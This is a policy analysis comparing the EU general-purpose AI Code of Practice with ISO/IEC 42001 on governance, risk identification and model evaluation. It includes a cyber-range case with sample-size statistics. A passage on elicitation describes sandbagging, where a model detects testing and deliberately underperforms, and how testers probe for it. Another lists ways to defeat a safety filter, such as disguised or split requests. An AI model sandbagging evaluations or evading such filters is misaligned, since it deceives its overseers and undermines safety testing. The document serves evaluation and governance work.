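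A reassessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the Signatory judges whether its processes suit the risks from its models, now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every time it has not followed the Framework since the last assessment, gives the reasons, and identifies anything it must do to keep following it. If it finds a risk of future lapses, it writes a remediation plan. Every update to the Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog with the reasons for each change. The Signatory must again give the AI Office access within five business days.

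### What the AIMS already supplies

Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* summarises clause 5.2 as requiring senior management to approve an AI policy that fits the organisation's purpose, guides its objectives and commits it to compliance and continual improvement. Two pages of principles can satisfy that clause. The policy is a sensible place to require staff to follow the Framework, but it cannot replace the Framework.

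Clause 6.2 requires the organisation to plan how it will achieve each AI objective, including what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will finish and how it will evaluate the result. A provider can therefore give a planned mitigation an owner and a deadline by making it an AI objective, for instance "tier 3 security controls ready for use by 30 June 2027". However, the standard does not require any objective to concern systemic risk.

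An internal audit under clause 9.2 comes close to an adherence assessment once the provider has made the Framework part of its AIMS. The auditor can then compare the Framework's trigger points with the test logs and report any skipped tests. Adequacy is harder to audit because an internal audit, like a certification audit, tests the management system and not the model, as *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors* notes.

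Adequacy fits better under clause 9.3, on management review, in which top management considers, at intervals the organisation chooses, whether the AIMS remains suitable, adequate and effective. A provider can combine this review with the Framework assessment if it holds the review at least every 12 months, or sooner when the Code calls for it, and includes people who understand the models. If the provider finds a lapse, it can follow the procedure in clause 10.2, on corrective action, by correcting the failure, finding its cause, acting on that cause and checking that the action worked.

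| Task under Commitment 1 | Closest requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| Set trigger points | Clause 8.2: risk assessments at planned intervals and on significant changes | Triggers tied to the model's development, with reasons |
| Set criteria and plan mitigations | Clause 6.1: risk criteria and treatment | Risk tiers, and mitigations for each |
| Forecast the next tier | None | Estimates with assumptions and uncertainties |
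| Describe outside influence on decisions | Clause 4.2: interested parties and their requirements | Whether outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and how |
| Reassess and update | Clauses 9.2, 9.3 and 10.2 | A 12-month limit, grounds for earlier reassessment, and a changelog |
| Give the AI Office access | None | Access within five business days |

Measures 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are all *partly covered*. For Measure 1.1, the standard requires the right kind of documents but does not specify most of their content. For Measure 1.2, on implementation, Clause 8 requires risk assessments, but not continuously throughout a model's lifecycle or in full before each release. For Measure 1.3, on updates, the provider mainly needs to add dates and triggers.

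Measure 1.4, on notifying the AI Office, is *not covered*. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes that Annex A includes a control under which organisations document their obligations to report information about an AI system. A provider can record the five-day deadline under this control, but the standard doesn't create it.

### Four responsibilities that Measure 8.1 separates

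Measure 8.1 requires a Signatory to define responsibilities for systemic risk across all levels of the organisation. It lists four responsibilities, which the Signatory allocates to suit its structure. The Measure also describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient, as far as it is appropriate for the risks from the Signatory's models. The description uses the EU term "management body", which covers both the directors who supervise a company and the executives who run it.

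| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A specific committee of the supervising directors, such as a risk committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, with operational managers under them |
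| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the owners' work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research, product development or similar core activities |
| Assurance | Telling the supervising directors, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate |

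A fast-growing laboratory is most likely to miss the condition in the third row, that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. An executive with a release date to meet has an incentive to accept reassuring test results.

The Code relaxes the arrangement for small and medium-sized companies and for small mid-caps, the next size up. One supervising director can have primary responsibility for oversight, and the supervising directors can themselves provide assurance by periodically assessing the processes. These companies need at least one executive assigned to support and monitoring, and the Code does not repeat the ban on that executive also running research or product development.

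The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/369* (2025) divides responsibility for the financial risks of EU operations in a similar way. It adopts the "three lines of defence" model, in which the departments that run the operations manage their risks and an independent chief risk officer forms a separate line.

ISO/IEC 42001 is much less specific about who holds which role. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities for relevant roles, including who ensures that the AIMS conforms to the standard and who reports on its performance. Control A.3.2, as ISMS.online summarises it, requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles and responsibilities. Neither prevents one person from holding two conflicting roles. The standard also does not require supervising directors to take part. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO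 42001 requirements* describes board involvement as something that can benefit an organisation, beyond the management commitment that the standard requires. Measure 8.1 is therefore *partly covered*.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is the most detailed official work on this Measure. The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published the study on 28 October 2026. It covers all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It reads the Measure as requiring providers to define and allocate all four responsibilities and to describe the allocation in the Framework. The study interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding provisions and related law, and its purpose. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the EU principle that a provision should have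 practical effect. It compares the Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, sets implementation priorities for each Measure, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Providers would benefit from going through the checklist before finalising job descriptions.

Interpreting the Measure by its purpose could change the answer in borderline cases. Suppose a company appoints a chief risk officer with no research duties, but the head of research sets the officer's pay and budget. This arrangement may satisfy the wording of the presumption, but the purpose is harder to satisfy because the officer would be monitoring the person who controls their pay. The study is not binding, and it may not count as the AI Office guidance that recital (i) of the Code refers to. But the AI Office is part of DG CNECT, so a provider that departs from the study should keep a record of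 its reasons.

### When the head of research chairs the risk committee

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees trains a frontier model and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes model training. Its head of research, an executive, runs the training teams and chairs the AI risk committee, which assesses risks, reviews test results and recommends whether to release each model.

The certification auditors find that the chief executive approved the role descriptions and that staff know who does what, so the company meets clause 5.3 and control A.3.2. They also confirm that internal auditors do not audit their own work, as clause 9.2 requires. They can raise a nonconformity over the head of research chairing the committee only if the company's own rules forbid it. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has a control on separating conflicting duties, but Annex A of ISO/IEC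 42001 has no equivalent.

Under the Code, the head of research is a suitable owner of systemic risk. But her committee handles support and monitoring, and the person responsible for that must not also run research. The committee also consists of executives, so it can't provide the oversight that the presumption assigns to supervising directors or an independent body. The company therefore falls outside the presumption on at least one point, and on two if no board committee oversees systemic risk. It has not necessarily breached Measure 8.1, because it can argue that another arrangement suits its structure. But it would have to explain to the AI Office why the person who wants to release a model should also lead its safety assessment.

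To come within the presumption, the company could make these changes:

1. The head of research gives up the chair but remains the owner of the risks that her teams create.
2. An executive without research or product duties, such as a chief risk officer, takes the chair and leads the risk assessments. The head of product would not qualify.
3. A committee of supervising directors takes on oversight of systemic risk, and its terms of reference say so.
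4. The head of internal audit reports to that committee on whether the processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.
5. The company updates the Framework and gives the AI Office access to the new version. It also changes the role descriptions in the AIMS, so that the next internal audit checks the new arrangement.

The new chair also needs staff who can run tests. Otherwise the committee will depend on results that the teams under the head of research choose to share.

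### Resources, risk culture and retaliation

Measure 8.2 addresses that problem by requiring management bodies to oversee the resources of everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power. Clause 7.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to provide the resources that the AIMS needs. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists headings in Annex B for guidance on documenting data, tooling, computing and human resources for AI systems. But a company can document that it has 20,000 chips without recording whether the monitoring team can use any of them, so Measure 8.2 is *partly covered*. A provider could close the gap by giving the monitoring team its own budget and computing allowance, and by reporting to the directors how much the team requested and how much it received.

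Measure 8.3 requires a Signatory to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The Code lists indicators, including:

- leaders who explain the Framework to staff;
- staff who can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns;
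- reporting channels that staff use and managers act on;
- annual information for workers about the whistleblower policy.

Another indicator is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who publishes information about systemic risks, or gives it to competent authorities, with reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. The Code presents this only as an example of a healthy culture, but the EU's whistleblower directive requires protection whether or not a company signed the Code. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of the Act.

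Measure 8.3 is *partly covered* by control A.3.3. As worded in Aviso Consultancy's *Reporting of concerns*, the control requires an organisation to have a process for reporting concerns about its "role with respect to an AI system throughout its life cycle". The guidance in Annex B recommends protecting people from reprisals, but an organisation can adapt that guidance, or omit the control if it gives reasons in the Statement of Applicability. A provider should extend the process to unreleased models, write the ban on retaliation into its policy, and keep survey results and records of how it handled each report.

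Records of how managers responded to staff concerns could also matter outside the EU. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company's culture put growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. Such records could support or undermine this unproven allegation.

### What OpenAI discloses about its Framework

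*Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) refers readers to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* for details of how OpenAI aligns with the Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code, and it also serves as the company's framework under a California law on frontier AI. The table compares this summary with the content that Measure 1.1 requires.

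| Required content | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|
| Trigger points | The release of an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed |
| Risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control; none yet for harmful manipulation |
| Mitigations for each tier | General descriptions that it does not link to particular tiers |
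| Forecasts of the next tier | None |
| Outside input | Experts may advise on a proposed release, and governments may give feedback on risky capabilities |
| Responsibilities | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited exercises oversight for EU purposes |
| Updates | Who can propose them, which boards see material changes, and a changelog within 30 days |

OpenAI's full Framework may cover what the published summary omits. Under Measure 10.2, Signatories publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove content to protect safeguards and commercial secrets. The AI Office sees the unredacted version. An outside reader cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI meets Measure 1.1, and would have to ask the company for the forecasts and the mitigations for each tier.

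The summary identifies who is responsible for oversight but not who holds the other three responsibilities. It refers readers to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal safety document that the company was rewriting in August. In the April 2025 version, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The presumption requires the executive who monitors risk to be separate from research and product, but this description does not establish whether that is the case. It is also unclear how much influence the directors of an Irish subsidiary have over decisions made elsewhere in the group.

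OpenAI commits to assessing its Framework at least every 12 months, starting from the dates the California law and the Code took effect. Under the Code, the period starts when the company places a model on the market, so OpenAI would need to check that its schedule meets both deadlines. OpenAI also describes its approach as "informed by" several standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a claim that it conforms to the standard or holds a certificate.

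In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's work comes closest to assurance in the sense of Measure 8.1, because Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, and ITPro reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. For any of the assessors' work to count as assurance under the presumption, someone would have to report the findings to the body that oversees systemic risk, which for EU purposes is the board of OpenAI Ireland.

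## Identifying systemic risks and evaluating the model

After adopting a Framework and assigning responsibility for it, a provider must apply it to a particular model. Under Commitment 2 the provider identifies the systemic risks, and under most of Commitment 3 it works out how likely and how severe the harm could be. An ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment follows a similar order, so staff at a certified company will recognise the steps. But the standard gives much less detail than the Code about what each step must contain, especially for model testing.

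### Drawing up the list of risks

Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory first lists the risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. Samwald and colleagues give five types of risk, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples the Signatory must draw on include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

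The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A systemic risk must meet all three conditions in the legal definition, which concern high-impact capabilities, impact on the EU market and spread. Other characteristics, such as harm that is hard to reverse or that spreads faster than safeguards can respond, only add weight. The possible sources of risk listed in the Code are 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and 13 affordances and other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users.

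Suppose a provider lists emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk to public mental health. Millions of people might use the model, so the risk could meet the conditions on impact and spread. But if people become just as dependent on much weaker chatbots, the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out. The provider should record this argument, because the Model Report has to describe how the provider identified the risks.

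A provider cannot leave out these four risks, which the Code specifies for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
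- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A provider that expects one of these risks to be low must still assess it, though the Code allows it to put less work into a low risk.

### Whose risk ISO/IEC 42001 manages

One could object that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation and not to the public. If that were right, an AIMS would contribute almost nothing to Commitments 2 and 3.

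The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to assess potential consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies". The organisation must also consider the results of its impact assessment under clause 6.1.4, which has to cover foreseeable misuse. Section A.5 of Annex A adds controls on impact assessment, including one on societal impacts. An organisation can exclude these controls but must still comply with clause 6.1.4.

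A narrower version of the objection is correct. Risk identification under clause 6.1.2 starts from the organisation's own AI objectives. If those objectives are accuracy, uptime and customer growth, someone using the model to plan a poisoning does not obviously hinder any of them. The impact assessment should identify this as foreseeable misuse, but the organisation then judges the risk by its own criteria, which may be lax.

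The impact assessment also covers only AI systems in the context of their deployment. A provider with a chatbot and a coding assistant could assess both properly without considering what customers might build on the underlying model.

Both problems are fairly easy to fix. The provider can adopt an AI objective such as "no model of ours materially increases the risk of large-scale harm to the public" and list the four specified risks under it. Clause 6.1.2 then brings those risks into the ordinary risk assessment. The provider can also carry out an impact assessment of the model itself, separately from its products.

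A note in ISO/IEC 42001 recommends the guidance standard ISO/IEC 23894 for analysing impacts on the organisation, individuals and societies within a single process. BSI publishes the European version as *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Using a single process suits a company where different teams manage the risk register and the impact assessments.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, covers how and when to do an impact assessment, at which life cycle stages, and how to document it. Its scope includes an AI system's "foreseeable applications", which suits a general-purpose model better than a scope limited to a single deployment context would. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* explains that the process covers benefits as well as harms. A provider that reuses the assessment template for the Code should record harms separately, so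 that a large expected benefit does not make a serious risk look smaller.

### Scenarios, evidence and estimates

For each systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios that describe how the harm might come about. The provider decides their number and level of detail, as long as both are appropriate. In one scenario for cyber offence, a criminal group with modest skills might use the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records. The choice of attacker affects later testing, because the provider's testers must match what that attacker could get out of the model.

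Measure 3.1 requires the provider to gather information that is relevant to the risk but does not depend on its model. It can search incident databases, review the scientific literature, study competing models, make forecasts, or interview experts and people the model might affect. For the hospital scenario, past ransomware cases would show which stages of an attack took criminals longest. The provider must use such information to design its tests. If attackers usually spend most of their time moving from one computer to the next, a quiz on security terms would be a poor test of how much the model helps them.

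Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which means working out the ways the model could lead to harm. The methods must be at least state of the art. In the hospital case, the group has to get past the model's safeguards, find a way into the network, gain control of more computers and encrypt the records before anyone stops it. The harm also depends on the hospital having no usable backup. The provider can then consider how much the model helps at each stage and which stages need testing.

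Measure 3.4 of the Code requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely, high impact", or a probability distribution. A verbal score is hard to check against later events. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to determine levels of risk, but they only have to assess likelihood "where applicable".

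| Measure | Closest requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the provider must add | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Identification | Clause 6.1.2: risks that help or hinder AI objectives | The five types of risk, the tests for systemic risk and the four specified risks | Partly covered |
| 2.2 Scenarios | Clause 6.1.4: consequences of foreseeable misuse | An account of how each systemic risk could come about | Partly covered |
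| 3.1 Model-independent information | Clauses 4.1 and 6.1.1: external context | Research on each systemic risk, in suitable depth | Partly covered |
| 3.2 Model evaluations | Control A.6.2.4: verification and validation | The requirements in Appendix 3 | Partly covered |
| 3.3 Risk modelling | None | Pathways from the model to the harm | Not covered |
| 3.4 Risk estimation | Clause 6.1.2: consequences, likelihood and level of risk | A probability in every case, and state-of-the-art methods | Partly covered |

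A provider can do routine updates when it repeats its risk and impact assessments under clauses 8.2 and 8.4, but has to schedule the Code's full assessment around each release.

### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, what its tools and access make possible, and what effects it has. A provider can choose from many methods, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The provider must also include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

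Samwald and colleagues set out the detailed rules in Appendix 3. The first requires every evaluation in a full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. A provider might show this with a large enough sample, a measure of statistical power, or repeated runs under different conditions. The provider also needs to keep test questions out of the training data, since a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. One precaution is a canary string, a unique marker in test files that lets developers filter those files out before training.

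External validity is how well the results predict behaviour outside the test. The provider can document the test environment and how it differs from the real world. For a simulated hospital network, the provider would record whether the simulation includes staff who respond to alarms. An evaluation is reproducible if other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this through outside replication or peer review, or by giving the AI Office secure access to enough of the test materials.

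### Finding out everything the model can do

A model may fail a hard task when a tester only types in the question, but succeed once it has a code editor, more time to reason and software that lets it check and retry its work. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities. Testers must at least match the elicitation skill of the people who would misuse the model in the provider's scenarios. If the criminals in the hospital scenario could fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, the testers must try that too. Testers must also at least match the model's expected use, including its tools and surrounding software.

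Expected use includes products the provider is only considering and known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own model. For most frontier models, this now means testing them as agents, which plan a task and carry out several steps with outside tools. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers have had to decide for themselves which tools are realistic to use in tests.

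A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The provider must use techniques that minimise this risk. For example, testers can read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. They can also fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. If its score then rises far more than training on those answers could explain, it may have been holding back. Neither check is conclusive, because the reasoning may not reflect what determines the model's answers, and fine-tuning may teach more than the testers expect.

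Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against people trying to defeat it. If the provider relies on a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, testers need to send disguised requests as well as plainly worded ones, split requests into harmless-looking parts, and try tricks that have already worked on other filters. The provider must also estimate how likely the filter is to become less effective.

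### Staff, time and outside evaluators

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what competence its staff need and to keep evidence of it. A provider can reuse those records if it adds the expertise each systemic risk requires.

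The teams also need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This version is often "helpful-only", meaning that its developers trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The provider must supply enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find software faults or refusals that artificially lower the scores.

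The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. That period covers designing or adapting the tests, correcting faults, running the tests and analysing the results. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, but a provider that allows only five should expect to explain why.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with the same standard of access, time and resources. "Independent" means that they do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management, and that they reach their conclusions free from its control. A small firm that earns most of its income from one laboratory could have trouble meeting this definition. The provider must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

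The Code allows a provider to proceed without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The second is when the provider searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found, but still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

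Together, these periods can take up eight weeks of a release schedule. Suppose a provider plans to release a model on Monday 11 October 2027. To give outside evaluators 20 business days, it must hand over the model by 13 September. If it first holds a public call for 20 business days, the call must open by 16 August. The provider would need more time to compare applicants, agree contracts and act on the findings.

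ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an organisation to use external evaluators, but clause 8.1 requires it to control relevant processes and services from outside suppliers. A purchasing department could easily apply this rule in a way that breaches the Code, for example by giving a manager the right to approve an evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator's contract should limit the provider's control to matters such as security and confidentiality.

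### When a model is similarly safe or safer

Appendix 2 lets a provider compare a model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. A new model might qualify for CBRN risks but not for cyber offence. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment, with acceptable risks and a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how the reference model works, and the Code assumes it does if it developed that model. Finally, the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

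The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
2. On relevant state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

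A smaller, cheaper version of a released model is the obvious candidate for the exemption from external evaluation. The provider must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks, and include a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The rule for models released before July 2025 is the weakest part of this arrangement. Such a model can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code, and it may have no known problems only because nobody looked for them. But capabilities have risen quickly since then, so few new frontier models should score low enough to benefit from the rule.

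### Where control A.6.2.4 stops

Control A.6.2.4 is the closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 to Appendix 3. It requires an organisation to define and document verification and validation measures for an AI system and to specify criteria for their use. Roughly, verification checks whether the system was built to specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Guidance in Annex B suggests addressing testing methods, representative test data, release criteria and acceptable error rates, and evaluating the system for risks to individuals and societies.

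Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation chooses its own test methods and pass mark, so two providers could test equally dangerous models to very different standards and both conform. Ordinary validation also has a different purpose from an evaluation under the Code. Someone validating a customer service system checks whether it answers correctly and will be satisfied if it doesn't write malware in the tests they run, whereas someone evaluating cyber risk has to find out whether a determined attacker could get it to write malware.

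The draft technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence*, gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It may help a provider document its test process, but it covers all kinds of AI systems, so the provider will still need methods designed for each systemic risk.

### How many attempts are enough

Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much can depend on a detail that A.6.2.4 leaves open. In April 2026, AISI reported on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company's network, and AISI estimated that it would take humans 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

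AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. It finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where every earlier model had failed. AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

The success rate on "The Last Ones" doubled, but ten attempts are too few to show how much the model improved. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with a result, is 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one, so the two intervals overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference, far above the conventional limit of 0.05. Chance alone could therefore explain the difference, although the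 "Cooling Tower" result is separate evidence of progress.

How many attempts would have been enough depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 60%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional limit. The usual approximation for the number of attempts per checkpoint is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 42

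A correction for small samples raises this to nearly 50. Other questions need different numbers:

| What the tester wants to establish, with 95% confidence | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| A success rate near 30%, to within 10 percentage points | About 80 |
| A success rate below 5%, if every attempt fails | 59 |
| A success rate below 1%, if every attempt fails | 299 |

The last two rows matter most for safety, because providers often want to show that a model cannot do something. Even a low success rate can be dangerous, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it is harmless.

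The Code requires internal validity in every full evaluation but does not set a number of attempts. It lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power as ways to demonstrate that validity. A provider that relied on ten attempts would have to explain why they were enough for its conclusion. Ten might well be enough to show that a model can sometimes complete an attack, since a single success establishes that, but not that a new checkpoint is no more capable than the last one. A provider that wanted to treat the new checkpoint as similarly safe also could not dismiss a rise from 3 to 6 successes as noise, because it has to allow for measurement error with a safety margin.

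More attempts would not correct every error. AISI gave the model a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt, and The Decoder reports that performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget might do better than any of these figures suggest, and repeating the test a thousand times at the same budget would not show how much better. Repetition would also be expensive, since 299 attempts would consume about 30 billion tokens if each used its full budget. A provider can get more information from each attempt by recording how many steps the model completed, as AISI did.

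The uncertainty carries over into the risk estimate under Measure 3.4. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 criminal groups a year try such an attack with the model, and that one in ten attacks that would succeed in the simulation also succeeds against a real, defended network. With a 30% success rate in the simulation, the provider would expect 1.2 successful attacks a year. Across the interval for the earlier checkpoint, the estimate ranges from about 0.3 to 2.6, a nearly tenfold difference that the provider would conceal by reporting only the middle number.

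An organisation could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without considering any of this. Under A.6.2.4, it might decide to run the range ten times and pass any model with fewer than five completions, in which case the earlier checkpoint would pass and the later one would fail. A model with a true success rate of 60% would pass about one time in six. Clause 9.1 requires methods that ensure "valid results", as applicable, and under the guidance in Annex B, performance criteria should inform the amount of data. An auditor who knows statistics could use those passages to question the ten attempts, but the standard does not require the auditor to do so.

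### What counts as state of the art

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that the Code also leaves much open, because many of its requirements depend on the "state of the art". *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify, who settles competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns more generally that the Act's reliance on standards and codes gives providers extensive discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents.

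The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". This definition does not settle whether 40 attempts at a cyber range are enough, but it means a provider cannot justify making only ten on the grounds that every other provider does the same. A provider may use a less advanced method only where that method conclusively rules out the systemic risk. The Code also has requirements that do not depend on the term, such as using external evaluators and running tests that match the skills of likely attackers. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of either.

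Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for judging claims that a method is state of the art. Providers must be able to adopt the method, its burden must be proportionate to its effectiveness, and outsiders must be able to check the evidence for it. Running 299 attempts at a long cyber range would be feasible and easy to check, but a provider could reasonably dispute whether the burden is proportionate. The Future Society (2026), which co-wrote the memo, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, which would give providers and outside researchers a common reference point.

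The evidence on how providers meet the requirement is thin. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies. This is useful evidence that the draft reflected ideas already current in the industry, not ones its drafters invented. However, they did not assess the quality of the work behind the documents, and they do not present the results as a sign of legal compliance. The third draft also had sixteen commitments where the final Code has ten, so readers need to match the findings to the final text before relying on them. Even a practice shared by five companies may fall short of the state of the art, which is supposed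 to go beyond best practice.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is closer to the final text. It compares eight companies' reports on elicitation with Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some CBRN tests, "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The institute's companion sheet, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), applies the same approach to external testing. These comparisons show which techniques companies disclose, but a company may do more than it publishes. Some of the eight, such as Meta, have not signed the Code.

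Providers can also draw on an example Framework by METR (2025), a research group that evaluates frontier models. It shows how a provider might word its undertakings on state-of-the-art elicitation, the three kinds of rigour and open-ended testing, much of it in the Code's own terms. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practice for automated evaluations, from multiple-choice tests to open-ended tasks that evaluators grade with a rubric. It does not cover how to build an evaluation, so a provider that follows it still has to justify its choice of tasks.

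Until the AI Office gives more guidance, a provider can best protect itself by writing a justification for each evaluation. It should set out which published methods the team considered, why the team chose the one it used, how many attempts it made and what budget it gave the model. Measure 10.1 already requires Signatories to keep track of their justification whenever they rely on a particular state-of-the-art method. A provider with an AIMS can require this record before anyone approves a test result under A.6.2.4.

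## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under both ISO/IEC 42001 and Commitment 4 of the Code, a provider decides whether to go ahead with a model by comparing the model's estimated risk with criteria the provider wrote itself. The two differ in what those criteria must contain and in what happens when a model fails them.

### How managers accept a risk under ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation sets its risk criteria under clause 6.1.1, compares its assessment results with those criteria under clause 6.1.2, and treats risks where needed under clause 6.1.3. Speeki notes that the organisation can rate risks in words or numbers, provided the process is consistent and documented.

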